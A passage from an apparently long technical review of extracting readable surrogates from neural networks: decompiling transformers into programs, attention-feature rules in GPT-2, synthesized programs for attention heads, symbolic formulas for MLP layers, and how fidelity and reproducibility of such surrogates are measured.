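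The program fails if a number occurs twice. In the list 6, 7, 6, 8, both 7 and 8 follow a 6, and line 4 would return a mixture of them. When only pairs of neighbouring tokens are unique, the network has to match two tokens at once. Huang and colleagues decompiled one such network at two points in its training. At step 3,300, it used two selectors, one for each token of the pair, and added their scores. By the end of training, an MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into one code, and a single selector compared the codes. The network was about equally accurate at both points, so the change in algorithm could not be detected from its test scores.

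### Programs with unnamed parts

Finite-state machines needed an extra state for each level of nested brackets. The decompiled programs compare counts instead. The shortest, for brackets nested up to four deep, has four lines. Those for depths of 2 and 12 use more complicated versions of the same method and have nine and 14 lines. The four-line program computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers so far, and passes them to an MLP. A share alone can't give the depth, because two unmatched brackets are a large share of a short string and a small share of a long one. But there is always exactly one start marker, so its share can serve as a unit. The MLP permits another opening bracket when

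share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of start markers

Multiplying through by the length gives "opening minus closing is less than four", which is the correct rule. Huang and colleagues had to work out this rule by looking at sample inputs, because the MLP matched nothing in the library.

Many lines in the published programs are like this. Library patterns replaced 34% of the selectors, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLPs. The sorting program has only five lines, but its selector is a learned table of over 22,000 entries, one for each pair of about 150 numbers. A later section discusses how to count size hidden in tables.

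Naming the parts can also reduce fidelity. It lowered match accuracy from 0.94 to 0.86 for one of the counting networks, and from 0.92 to 0.80 for a network that solves three interleaved majority votes. Both still count as successes because the 0.9 threshold applies to the pruned program before this last step, although their final programs score below it. Average match accuracy across all the decompiled networks stayed at 0.95.

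### Which networks decompile

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They counted a network as generalizing if it got at least 90% of the longest inputs (101 to 150 tokens) right. For each task they kept the network that generalized best, and sometimes others for comparison. These are the 2026 results by task:

| | Generalized and decompiled | Generalized, not decompiled | Did not generalize, not decompiled |
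|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The three algorithmic tasks without generalization were binary addition, copying strings of two repeated symbols, and parity (whether the number of 1s is odd). The three languages also depend on whether a count is odd or divisible by three. The method did decompile a network for strings with an even number of a's and no other letters. In that language, the position alone shows whether the count is even, and a transformer receives positions as part of its input.

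No network in this evaluation was decompiled without generalizing. The pattern is less strict in a second experiment, in which Huang and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights:

| Task | Generalized, of 10 | Decompiled, of 10 | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
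| Copying, unique tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, unique pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Counting up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At least three of these networks generalized but were not successfully decompiled, and at least three were decompiled but did not generalize. The latter may have narrowly missed the 90% cutoff. Generalization and decompilation are still strongly linked overall, which supports the conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs when they implement short programs.

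The last column shows that networks trained on the same task often yield the same program. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter yielded the same one, although pruning had left them with seven different sets of connections. The sets differed in details that a D-RASP program leaves out, such as which head computes the average.

### What a failure to decompile means

Huang and colleagues argue that one shouldn't expect to decompile a network that doesn't generalize, because it probably relies on a tangle of heuristics and has no short program to find. They regard such a failure as a finding about the network, not a defect of the method. But the method could also miss a short program that is there. The five languages that generalized without decompiling are a good test, because the networks for all five were 100% accurate at every length:

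| Language | Layers and heads per layer | A short rule |
|---|---|---|
| No three 0s in a row | 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 may follow unless the last two symbols are both 0 |
| Brackets at most 3 deep | 1 layer, 1 head | The rule for depth 4, with 3 in place of 4 |
| a's in multiples of four | 2 layers, 1 head | The string may end at every fourth position |
| Repetitions of abab | 1 layer, 1 head | Alternate a and b, and the string may end at every fourth position |
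| Strings of 0, 1 and 2 that end in a 0 and then any number of 2s | 1 layer, 1 head | The string may end if the latest symbol other than 2 is a 0 |

D-RASP can express each of these rules in a few lines, at least for inputs up to the 150 tokens used in the tests. For the last and least obvious rule, one selector can favour later positions, and another can subtract a large amount wherever the token is a 2. Attention then goes to the latest symbol other than 2, which is all the rule needs. Huang and colleagues point out that C-RASP, a related dialect limited to counting, can't express this language, and they take the failure to decompile as agreement with that theory. But the limit applies to C-RASP without positions, and D-RASP has them.

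A network doesn't necessarily use a short program just because one exists for its task. But three of the five networks have only one layer with one head, and by the count used above, the full translation of such a network has only 20 lines before pruning. The program would have been short whatever the network had learned, although its MLP could still be hard to read. Layer normalization prevented the translation in all five cases, because match accuracy fell below 0.9 as soon as the method made the normalization linear.

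The networks for brackets at most two and three deep have the same size and differ only in learning rate, yet the first decompiled and the second didn't. So for these languages, the more plausible explanation is that the method missed a short program because it couldn't express part of the network. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen but call it uncommon. It may have happened for five of the 14 languages on which the networks generalized.

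They also pruned the failed networks while leaving layer normalization intact, and most still needed a large share of their connections. This favours their interpretation for the larger networks, but it is weak evidence for a network with one layer and one head, which has only 13 connections between components before pruning.

The networks that didn't generalize pose a different problem, because the program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including long ones on which the network makes erratic mistakes. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond 100, and required a match only up to 50. This let them decompile three of the six. These three have a simple description on the inputs they were trained for, but it doesn't explain their errors on longer ones.

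For the other three, making layer normalization linear still reduced match accuracy almost to zero, even on inputs the networks handled nearly perfectly. Huang and colleagues conclude that these networks are complex even on short inputs. But the bracket network failed at the same step, so the result could also mean that a simple computation depends on layer normalization. Adding layer normalization to D-RASP as an elementwise operation would make the translation exact again. However, its output would mix tokens and positions, so the matrices that use it would no longer have the readable rows and columns that made the other programs easy to interpret.

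## Extracting rules and equations from parts of a language model

The full translation of the four-layer network that Huang and colleagues decompiled was 16 million lines long. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. By the same count, each layer multiplies the number of variables by 26, so the full translation would contain about 2 × 10¹⁷ variables. Huang and colleagues' staged pruning works because a network trained on one small task can lose most of its connections, but a language model must predict the next token in any kind of text and uses different components for different texts.

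Researchers therefore extract surrogates for parts of pretrained language models. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. They warn against using the obvious parts, because a single neuron or attention head often responds to several unrelated things and a whole layer is too coarse.

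### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder looks for better units. The activation at one position in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers, and the autoencoder approximates it as a weighted sum of directions from a much larger dictionary:

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Each direction d is a feature, and f(x) is how active that feature is. The autoencoder computes f(x) as a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with negative results set to zero. Training makes the approximation close while penalizing activity, so only a few features are active at a time. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", where the active features might stand for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". But nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so nobody can directly check whether an autoencoder has found them, and any rule about features is uncertain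 for the same reason.

People usually interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) proposes another method, which uses the weights. Comparing a feature with the model's input token embeddings shows which tokens tend to activate it, and comparing it with the output token embeddings shows which tokens it makes more likely. A feature can be easy to interpret from its input tokens but not from its output tokens, or the reverse.

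### Attention rules in GPT-2 small

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for when a feature becomes active. Friedman had earlier led the work on Transformer Programs, but this paper used an ordinary network, GPT-2 small. They used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features for the inputs to attention, and trained a new one with 2,048 features on the output of each of the 144 heads.

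An output feature u is active when the positions the head attends to contain input features that promote it. Two scores, both computed from the weights, capture this:

value score of k = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

attention score of q and k = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

The value score measures how much input feature k promotes u when the head attends to it. The attention score measures how strongly a position with feature q attends to one with feature k. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V are the head's weights. Huang and colleagues' selectors use the same algebra, with tokens and positions in place of features.

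When both scores are positive, the pair gives a skip-gram rule: u is active if k appeared earlier and q is present now. There are about 600 million possible pairs, so Friedman and colleagues narrow them down:

1. Take the 100 input features with the highest value scores.
2. For each of these, take the 100 features with the highest attention scores. This leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by using gradients to estimate how much each pair affects the output feature on a small set of training passages.
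4. Keep the top pairs, and predict that u is active whenever at least one of them matches.

One feature in the first layer is active at the end of fragments such as "If that's his attitude, then". The input feature with the highest value score responds to "If", and the feature that attends to it most strongly responds to "then". The single rule "If … then" explains most of this feature's behaviour. A feature related to cars needs a longer list of rules, which pair "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck" earlier in the text with words such as "sober" or "cruise" at the current position.

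These rules are readable because each input to the first layer corresponds to a single token. In later layers, the conditions are features that earlier layers have already mixed, so describing them requires rules whose conditions are themselves described by rules, and there are no rules for the MLPs in between. The output feature also has no formal description. Friedman and colleagues illustrate the idea with "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", but the rules they tested predict whether a feature is active, not which word comes next.

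### How well the rules predict a feature

For each head, the researchers sampled 100 features and tested each feature's rules on equal numbers of passages where the feature was most active and where it was inactive. Precision is the share of "active" predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of active passages that the rules find, and F1 combines the two. For comparison, always predicting "active" would give a precision of 50%, recall of 100% and F1 of 0.67.

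In these 2025 tests, F1 improved as the researchers added rules, and they report that about 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. Ranking by gradients found more of the active passages with fewer rules, but with somewhat lower precision. Features in higher layers needed more rules and still had lower scores. A hundred rules is a long description of one feature, and the 144 output autoencoders contain 294,912 features.

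The balanced test gives higher precision than ordinary text would. Suppose a feature is active at 1% of positions, and its rules match 90% of the active positions and 10% of the inactive ones. On a balanced test, precision is 90%. In ordinary text, the rules correctly match 0.9% of all positions and wrongly match 9.9%, so precision is only about 8%. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that randomly chosen inactive passages rarely resemble the active ones. A passage that contains "If" and "then" but leaves the feature inactive would be a harder test.

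### Absence and counting rules

A head's attention weights sum to one, so a word that attracts attention takes it away from other words. One first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" attends to an earlier "://". If "twitter" also appears, the feature is suppressed:

| Earlier token | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

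The value score of "twitter" is barely negative, so "twitter" must suppress the feature mostly by diverting attention from "://". Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, and "twitter" a distractor. Someone who reads only the passages that activate the feature would probably miss the rule, because nothing in them shows that a word's absence matters.

The paper gives different figures for how common absence rules are. The abstract says over a quarter of features in the first layer. The introduction says over a third of skip-gram features, apparently also in the first layer, and the results section says a majority of skip-gram features, without naming a layer. A layer-by-layer breakdown in an appendix shows that the share rises with depth. This would explain how a minority in the first layer becomes a majority overall, but not why the two first-layer figures differ.

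All three figures count features whose weights allow for a distractor. For each output feature, the researchers took the top pair, k and q, and looked for any other input feature that q attends to more strongly than it attends to k and that has a negative value score. One match among 24,576 features is enough for the output feature to be counted, however weak the match's effect. Distractors are less common in actual text, appearing in 5% to 25% of the passages that match a skip-gram rule. To test their effect, the researchers added one to four copies of the distracting word to the start of passages that activated first-layer features. The features' activity fell further with each copy, although part of the drop could come from adding any words, since they also compete for attention.

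Counting rules depend on how often a word occurs. Suppose a head gives equal attention to the start marker and to every "games", and none to other words. The total share of attention on "games" is then 1/2 if the word occurs once, 2/3 if it occurs twice and 3/4 if it occurs three times. A feature that activates when this share exceeds 0.6 becomes active at the second occurrence. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" is repeated, but they present only a few such cases and don't extract counting rules automatically.

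Their procedure also assumes that the same feature attracts attention and promotes the output. This assumption fails for a feature that responds when the previous word is an adjective, because the previous word's position attracts the attention and its meaning promotes the output.

### Rules for vision transformers

Researchers have also extracted rules over sparse features from transformers that classify images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes one such method, NeSyViT, but doesn't give test scores or model sizes. NeSyViT replaces the network's final classification layer with a new one, trained with penalties that keep most units off and push the rest towards exactly 0 or 1. A rule learner then turns these on/off values into an ordered list of rules. The method names each unit by comparing the image regions it responds to with regions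 that people have labelled.

One resulting rule classifies an image as a bathroom if the network detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. A photograph of a forest would also satisfy these conditions, so the rule only works as part of a list for a fixed set of scenes. Sawant and Krejčí caution that such rules often approximate a network's decisions rather than the computation behind them. In this case the rules also depend on a layer that the original network didn't have.

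### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model propose code for individual heads. They studied all 1,664 heads in four models: BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, the largest of which has about three billion weights. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on simple children's stories and record where each head attends.
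2. Give a summary of the strongest attention weights to Claude Sonnet 4, and ask for a Python function that predicts the head's attention from the text alone.
3. Show Claude the function's best and worst predictions, and ask for one revision.
4. Keep whichever version does better on new text.
5. Compare every head with all the programs written for that model, and assign it the one that fits best.

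The whole library cost about $150 in fees. For one GPT-2 head, the examples in the prompt show nearly every token attending to itself with a weight above 0.96, which is easy to express in code. Other heads need information about grammar, so the programs may call spaCy, a language-processing package. Its parsers are usually trained models, so a program that uses one isn't as short as it looks.

Fit is measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights for each pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If the real weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0, the IoU is 0.7 ÷ 1.3 = 0.54. Hayes and colleagues report average IoUs for the best programs of 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama-3B, though an appendix gives 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama. BERT, whose heads can attend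 to later tokens as well as earlier ones, was harder to fit.

The last step of the procedure made a large difference. For 95.8% of GPT-2 heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama heads, the best program was one that Claude wrote for a different head. Many of the best programs simply attend to the first token, a common pattern in heads that contribute little on a given text.

The researchers also put the programs into the models to test whether a program that closely matches a head's attention weights can do the head's work. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They report that replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with those the programs fit best, raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category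 raised it by more than 1,000% when they replaced only 5% to 10% of the heads.

Deleting the heads is a more demanding comparison because it tests whether they were needed at all. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had the same effect until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted.

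Hayes and colleagues also tested the models on six question-answering benchmarks and found no significant loss with 30% to 40% of heads replaced by programs. They conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting the same heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them, until about half were deleted in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. For these two models, the benchmark results mostly show that answering the questions didn't require those heads. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence that the programs do some of the heads' work.

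The programs also replace only the part of each head that determines where it attends. The original weights still determine what information it copies.

### Formulas in place of MLP layers

Tan and colleagues, who extracted force laws from graph networks, also applied PySR to the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model. Each MLP takes in 1,536 numbers and outputs 1,536, far too many for symbolic regression. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which recorded data vary most, to reduce the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to eight. PySR then fitted eight formulas for each layer.

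They replaced the layers one at a time, starting with those whose replacement did the least damage. One comparison skips the MLPs entirely. Another compresses the inputs and outputs in the same way but still runs the original MLP between them. The unmodified model has a perplexity of 10.79 on the test text, and these 2026 results show how much each change adds:

| Layers replaced | Formulas | Compression only | Skipping the MLPs | Gain in speed from formulas |
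|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 28.8% |

With up to three layers replaced, the formulas and compression alone raise perplexity by nearly the same amount. Tan and colleagues conclude that reducing the dimensions, not fitting the formulas, causes most of the increase. Some of the layers they left in place are exceptions. In the second layer, for example, compression alone adds 4.8 to perplexity, while the formulas add almost 2,000.

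Skipping one MLP worsens performance by 0.57 and replacing it with formulas worsens it by 0.44, so the formulas recover only about a fifth of what the layer contributes. With seven layers replaced, the formulas recover about a third and do better than compression with the original MLPs. They were fitted to imitate those MLPs, so their advantage can't come from imitating them more accurately. Tan and colleagues didn't test simpler replacements, such as a constant or a weighted sum of the 32 inputs, which might have worked just as well.

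The method speeds up a model modestly. Replacing one to seven layers makes the model 2% to 19% faster and saves up to 18.7% of its memory. By Tan and colleagues' own measurements, only the versions with one to four layers replaced are on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among models of similar size, although the paper places all seven there. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has the same perplexity as the version with five layers replaced, 14.21, and is 14% faster. It is also faster and has lower perplexity than the versions with six and seven layers replaced.

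The formulas explain very little. The force laws were readable because their variables were distances and masses. Here, each variable is a weighted sum of 1,536 activations that nobody has named, and converting to and from these variables takes 61,440 weights per layer. PySR needs a short list of variables, which PCA provides, but the variables have no names. Sparse autoencoder features would be easier to name, but there are thousands of them.

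### Formulas for a model's arithmetic

Formulas are easier to interpret when the inputs are ordinary numbers. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in strings of six binary digits. They then fitted formulas to its answers, treating the whole model as a function of the numbers in the question. For multiplication, they report

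x₀x₁ + x₁ / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)

The first term is the correct product, and they interpret the second as a systematic error. For 484 × 726, which is 351,384, the second term would make the answer about 165 too low. But the sine varies almost randomly from one whole number to the next, and the fraction becomes very large wherever its denominator is close to zero. A term like this can fit a few scattered mistakes without describing how the model makes them. The formula would have to predict the model's errors on new multiplications to support their interpretation.

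For every task except counting, PySR's candidates included the correct formula, but the automatic selection rule chose a longer one. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model mostly gets these tasks right. They suggest that counting was harder because of theoretical limits on how transformers count. But those limits concern inputs of unbounded length, and there are only 64 strings of six binary digits, so a transformer could in principle memorize every answer.

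## Testing whether the surrogate matches the network

The fidelity figures in the earlier sections measure different things. Lal and Mithal counted matching labels, Tan and colleagues measured changes in perplexity, and Huang and colleagues counted an input as a match only if the program and the network agreed on the whole sequence. A good score on one measure does not reliably predict the score on another.

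### Four measures of fidelity

All four measures compare the surrogate's output R(x) with the network's output N(x) for inputs x from a stated distribution. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) includes the input distribution in its definition of error.

**Label agreement** suits classifiers. It is the fidelity formula from the first section.

**Relative error** suits numerical outputs:

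relative error = mean of (R(x) − N(x))² ÷ variance of N(x)

The fraction of unexplained variance is the mean squared error between the surrogate's and the network's outputs, divided by the variance of the network's outputs. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a surrogate that always outputs the network's average. Bonasera and Carrizosa list it among the common measures. The division matters because a mean squared error of 4 is small if the network's outputs have a variance of 400, but if the variance is 4, a surrogate that always outputs the average has the same error.

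**KL divergence** suits networks that output probabilities. For one input it is

KL = sum over answers y of N(y) × ln(N(y) ÷ R(y))

where N(y) and R(y) are the probabilities that the network and the surrogate give to answer y. The score is the average over inputs, and zero means identical probabilities. It can disagree sharply with label agreement:

| Network's probability of "yes" | Surrogate's probability of "yes" | Same label? | KL divergence |
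|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | yes | 0.31 |
| 51% | 49% | no | 0.0008 |

KL divergence becomes infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to an answer to which the network gives a nonzero probability. It is therefore unsuitable for rule lists that output only "yes" or "no".

**Match accuracy** suits sequences:

match accuracy = Prob[R(x) and N(x) agree at every scored position]

### Reading a fidelity score

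Suppose a network answers "no" to 950 of 1,000 inputs. The surrogate "always no" then has a label agreement of 95%. A second surrogate finds 20 of the 50 "yes" cases and wrongly answers "yes" to ten others. It disagrees with the network on 40 inputs, so its agreement is 96%. That looks like a tiny improvement, but it removes a fifth of the constant's disagreements:

(96 − 95) ÷ (100 − 95) = 20%

The surrogate also looks excellent if its score is reported without the constant's score for comparison, even though it misses 60% of the cases in which the network answers "yes". Separate scores for each answer would show this. Relative error doesn't need a separate baseline because it already compares the surrogate with a constant.

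Sequences can make the same surrogate look much better or much worse. If it agrees with the network at 99% of positions, and disagreements at different positions are independent, the match accuracy over 50 positions is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Match accuracy is the share of sequences in which the surrogate agrees with the network at every position. For sequences of 50 positions, if disagreements were independent, the surrogate would have to agree at about 99.8% of positions to reach the match accuracy of 90% that Huang and colleagues require. Real disagreements are rarely independent. With 99% agreement per position, match accuracy is 99% if the disagreements fill a few whole sequences, but 50% if no sequence contains more than one. Neither score can be calculated from the other, so a paper on sequences should report both.

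Even perfect agreement on a random sample only puts an upper limit on the disagreement rate. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network on all of 1,000 random inputs. If the true disagreement rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The rate is therefore at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. For n random inputs with no disagreements, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

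This calculation assumes that the researchers chose the surrogate before the test. If they tried 1,000 surrogates on the same inputs and kept one with a perfect score, some of its success could be luck, and the limit rises to about 1%. More importantly, the limit applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs, which is why random tests could miss the errors that L* found in the email-address network.

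Formal verification can replace random tests with a limit on the surrogate's error that holds for every input in a defined set. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied it to GPT-2 and two kinds of replacement for its internal activations, sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Transcoders imitate a layer's computation with sparse features. A verifier calculated an upper limit on the largest gap between original and replacement, and a search for damaging inputs gave a lower limit. Both limits rose in later layers, so loose upper limits alone don't explain the growing gap. The gap was generally larger for transcoders, which have the harder task. A replacement with a large worst-case gap can still be accurate on ordinary text.

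### Inputs unlike the test set

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how changing the inputs affects fidelity. They simplified parts of trained transformers, rather than extracting symbolic programs, and compared each simplified network with the original. Researchers commonly use the same kinds of simplification before interpreting a model.

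The simplifications concern attention, where a head's scores come from comparing a query (a list of numbers for the attending position) with a key (a list for the other position). The researchers tried three changes:

- **Fewer dimensions.** Keep only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most, found by singular value decomposition (SVD) on 1,000 training sequences.
- **Clustering.** Group the queries and keys from the same sequences, and replace each one with the centre of its group.
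- **One-hot attention.** Give all the attention to the highest-scoring position. This change doesn't depend on any data.

The first task used strings of balanced brackets, known as Dyck languages, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. A transformer with two layers and one head per layer had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening ones. It learned roughly the method a person might write. The first layer works out the nesting depth at each position, and the second looks for the latest unmatched opening bracket at the right depth. The researchers simplified the second layer:

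| Test strings | Original network | Queries and keys cut from 32 dimensions to 4 | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns of opening and closing, new bracket types | Perfect accuracy | Nearly 100% the same predictions | Close match |
| New patterns, same maximum depth | Nearly perfect accuracy | Considerably lower agreement | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% accuracy | Lower agreement | Slightly more accurate than the original |

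Someone who tested the four-dimensional version only on familiar patterns would conclude that four dimensions explain the head. They would then wrongly predict that the network fails on new patterns, but it handles them almost perfectly. Clustering produced the same kind of gap.

The errors suggest that the simplified versions keep whether a depth is odd or even, which is a prominent feature of the queries and keys, but lose some of the finer information that separates a depth of 6 from a depth of 8. As a result, they often attend to a bracket whose depth is wrong by two. Knowing whether a depth is odd or even is usually enough for the familiar patterns, which are all short. But length doesn't fully explain the errors, because the simplified versions also made them on new patterns of at most 32 symbols.

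One-hot attention failed in the opposite direction, by making the simplified network more accurate than the original on deeply nested strings. On these strings, the original sometimes gives the most attention to the correct bracket but too much to others, and the mixture leads to a wrong answer. One-hot attention keeps only the bracket with the most attention, which corrects the mistake. The simplified network's accuracy on deep nesting therefore overestimates the original's.

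The second task was predicting the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer on Java functions nested up to three deep, then reduced the dimensions of one head at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. The gap was largest for predictions that depend on an exact earlier symbol, such as repeating a variable name. Reducing the most sensitive head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. That head appears to be part of an induction head, the copying mechanism that Huang and colleagues recovered as a program.

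Some changes of inputs caused no gap. Agreement was no worse on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human programmers leave other clues about which bracket comes next. In an experiment on translating instructions into commands, new combinations with the verb "jump" caused no gap, but longer sequences caused a small one. The researchers used small networks and simplified one component at a time, so we can't predict from these results how a surrogate for a whole language model would behave.

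The results matter for symbolic surrogates because clustering is also the first step in many methods for extracting finite-state machines. If the clusters omit a distinction that the network relies on for unfamiliar inputs, no machine built from them can recover it. Fitting the clusters to a wider range of inputs may help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that SVD may still discard a feature that is important for generalization if it accounts for little of the variation.

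### Same outputs, different computation

Even perfect agreement on every possible input would leave a question open. These two programs both return the larger of two numbers:

```python
def larger_by_choice(a, b):
    return a if a > b else b

def larger_by_arithmetic(a, b):
    total = a + b
    gap = abs(a - b)
    return (total + gap) / 2
```

For 7 and 3, the second program computes (10 + 4) ÷ 2 = 7. The two programs agree for all pairs of numbers, so comparing outputs cannot show which one a network uses. Both are realistic candidates, because Zhang and colleagues' networks learned to find a maximum by arithmetic in one version and by copying the larger number in another.

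Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish external fidelity, which concerns a model's outputs, from internal fidelity, which concerns how the model reaches them. Researchers often estimate internal fidelity by ranking the input features by importance, once for the network and once for the surrogate, and comparing the rankings. This can expose a surrogate that relies on the wrong features, but it can't tell the two programs above apart, because a and b are equally important in both.

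An intervention on the network's internal states can separate them. Suppose researchers believe that a network uses the arithmetic program and that they have found the activation that stores the gap:

1. Run the network on 7 and 3, where the gap should be 4.
2. Run it on 12 and 2, where the gap should be 10, and record the activation.
3. Run it on 7 and 3 again, but replace the activation with the recorded one.

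The arithmetic program predicts an output of (10 + 10) ÷ 2 = 10. Neither of the original inputs is 10, so a network that just copied the larger one wouldn't produce it. If the output is 10, and the same kind of swap works for many other pairs, the researchers have evidence that the network computes a gap and uses it. If the output stays at 7, either the program is wrong or they looked for the gap in the wrong part of the network.

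Swapping goes further than the causal pruning used to decompile transformers, because it tests whether a connection carries the particular quantity that the program names, not just whether the connection is necessary. It also goes further than a linear probe, which can find a quantity that the network never uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes such tests in its definition of a mechanistic explanation, which must identify specific components, show how they fit together, predict behaviour on new examples, and correctly predict the effect of changing the components. By that standard, most of the rules and trees in the earlier sections only describe behaviour.

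The same issue arises when researchers study a more readable replacement for a network, such as a set of transcoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the replacement may contain features and circuits that don't exist in the original. It proposes treating the replacement as a causal abstraction, meaning that changing one of its variables should have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the practical test of making the predicted change in the original network and observing its output.

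An intervention that swaps activations can create a combination that no real input produces, and the network's response to it may be irrelevant to normal behaviour. Intervention scores can also rank explanations wrongly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits, small sets of connected components that should account for a behaviour. It found pairs of equal size in which the circuit with the higher intervention score reproduced the network's behaviour less well. Replacing everything outside a circuit can distort its score by changing the conditions in which the circuit operates. Comparing outputs is therefore still necessary after testing internal states.

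### Different surrogates from the same network

Pedagogical methods usually draw random inputs for the network to label, and a new draw can produce a different surrogate. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) measured how often this happens. The black box in that study was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, but the procedure needs only the black box's outputs, so it would work the same way on a neural network.

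They extracted 100 trees from each forest, with new random inputs every time. One version drew a fixed number of inputs at the start, nine times as many as in the training data. The other kept drawing inputs at each node until it was confident that a new sample would lead to the same test, up to a limit of 500,000. These are the 2018 results for four of the eight data sets:

| Data set | Different trees, fixed sample | Different trees, adaptive sample | Copies of the most common adaptive tree |
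|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Red wine quality | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

With a fixed sample, almost every extraction produced a different tree on most of the data sets. Yet trees extracted with fixed and adaptive sampling matched their forests about equally well, on roughly 80% of inputs or more. A fidelity score therefore does not show whether repeating the extraction would produce a different explanation.

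The cause is close competition between tests. If two tests at a node separate the classes almost equally well, chance decides between them, and every test further down the tree may change as a result. The number of inputs needed for a reliable choice is about

n = 2z²v ÷ d²

where d is the difference in quality between the two tests, v is the variance of that difference for a single input, and z depends on the required confidence. For 90% confidence, z is 1.28. With v = 0.5 and d = 0.01, the node needs about 16,000 inputs. If d is 0.001, it needs 1.6 million, more than three times the limit. TREPAN's experiments used 1,000 or 10,000 per node.

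How much this matters depends on the purpose. Zhou and colleagues argue that if a tree replaces the original model, it correctly explains its own predictions even if chance influenced its structure. If it is supposed to reveal how the original model works, it should be reproducible. Different trees may still give nearly the same answers. The consistency criterion of 1995 can check this, and Schaaf and colleagues write it as a formula:

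consistency = Prob[R₁(x) = R₂(x) = … = Rₛ(x)]

The formula also applies to repeated extractions from one network. High fidelity doesn't guarantee high consistency. With two classes, two trees that each match the network on 80% of inputs can disagree with each other on up to 40% of them.

The adaptive samples made the trees much more reproducible without noticeably improving their fidelity, so a stable tree isn't necessarily a faithful one. The experiment also kept each forest fixed, so it doesn't show how much the trees would change if the forest were retrained. A follow-up, *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022), extends the procedure to other surrogates, including the expression trees that symbolic regression produces. It concludes that the method is impractical for very complex surrogates because a stable choice requires too many inputs.

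### Faithful rules that mislead people

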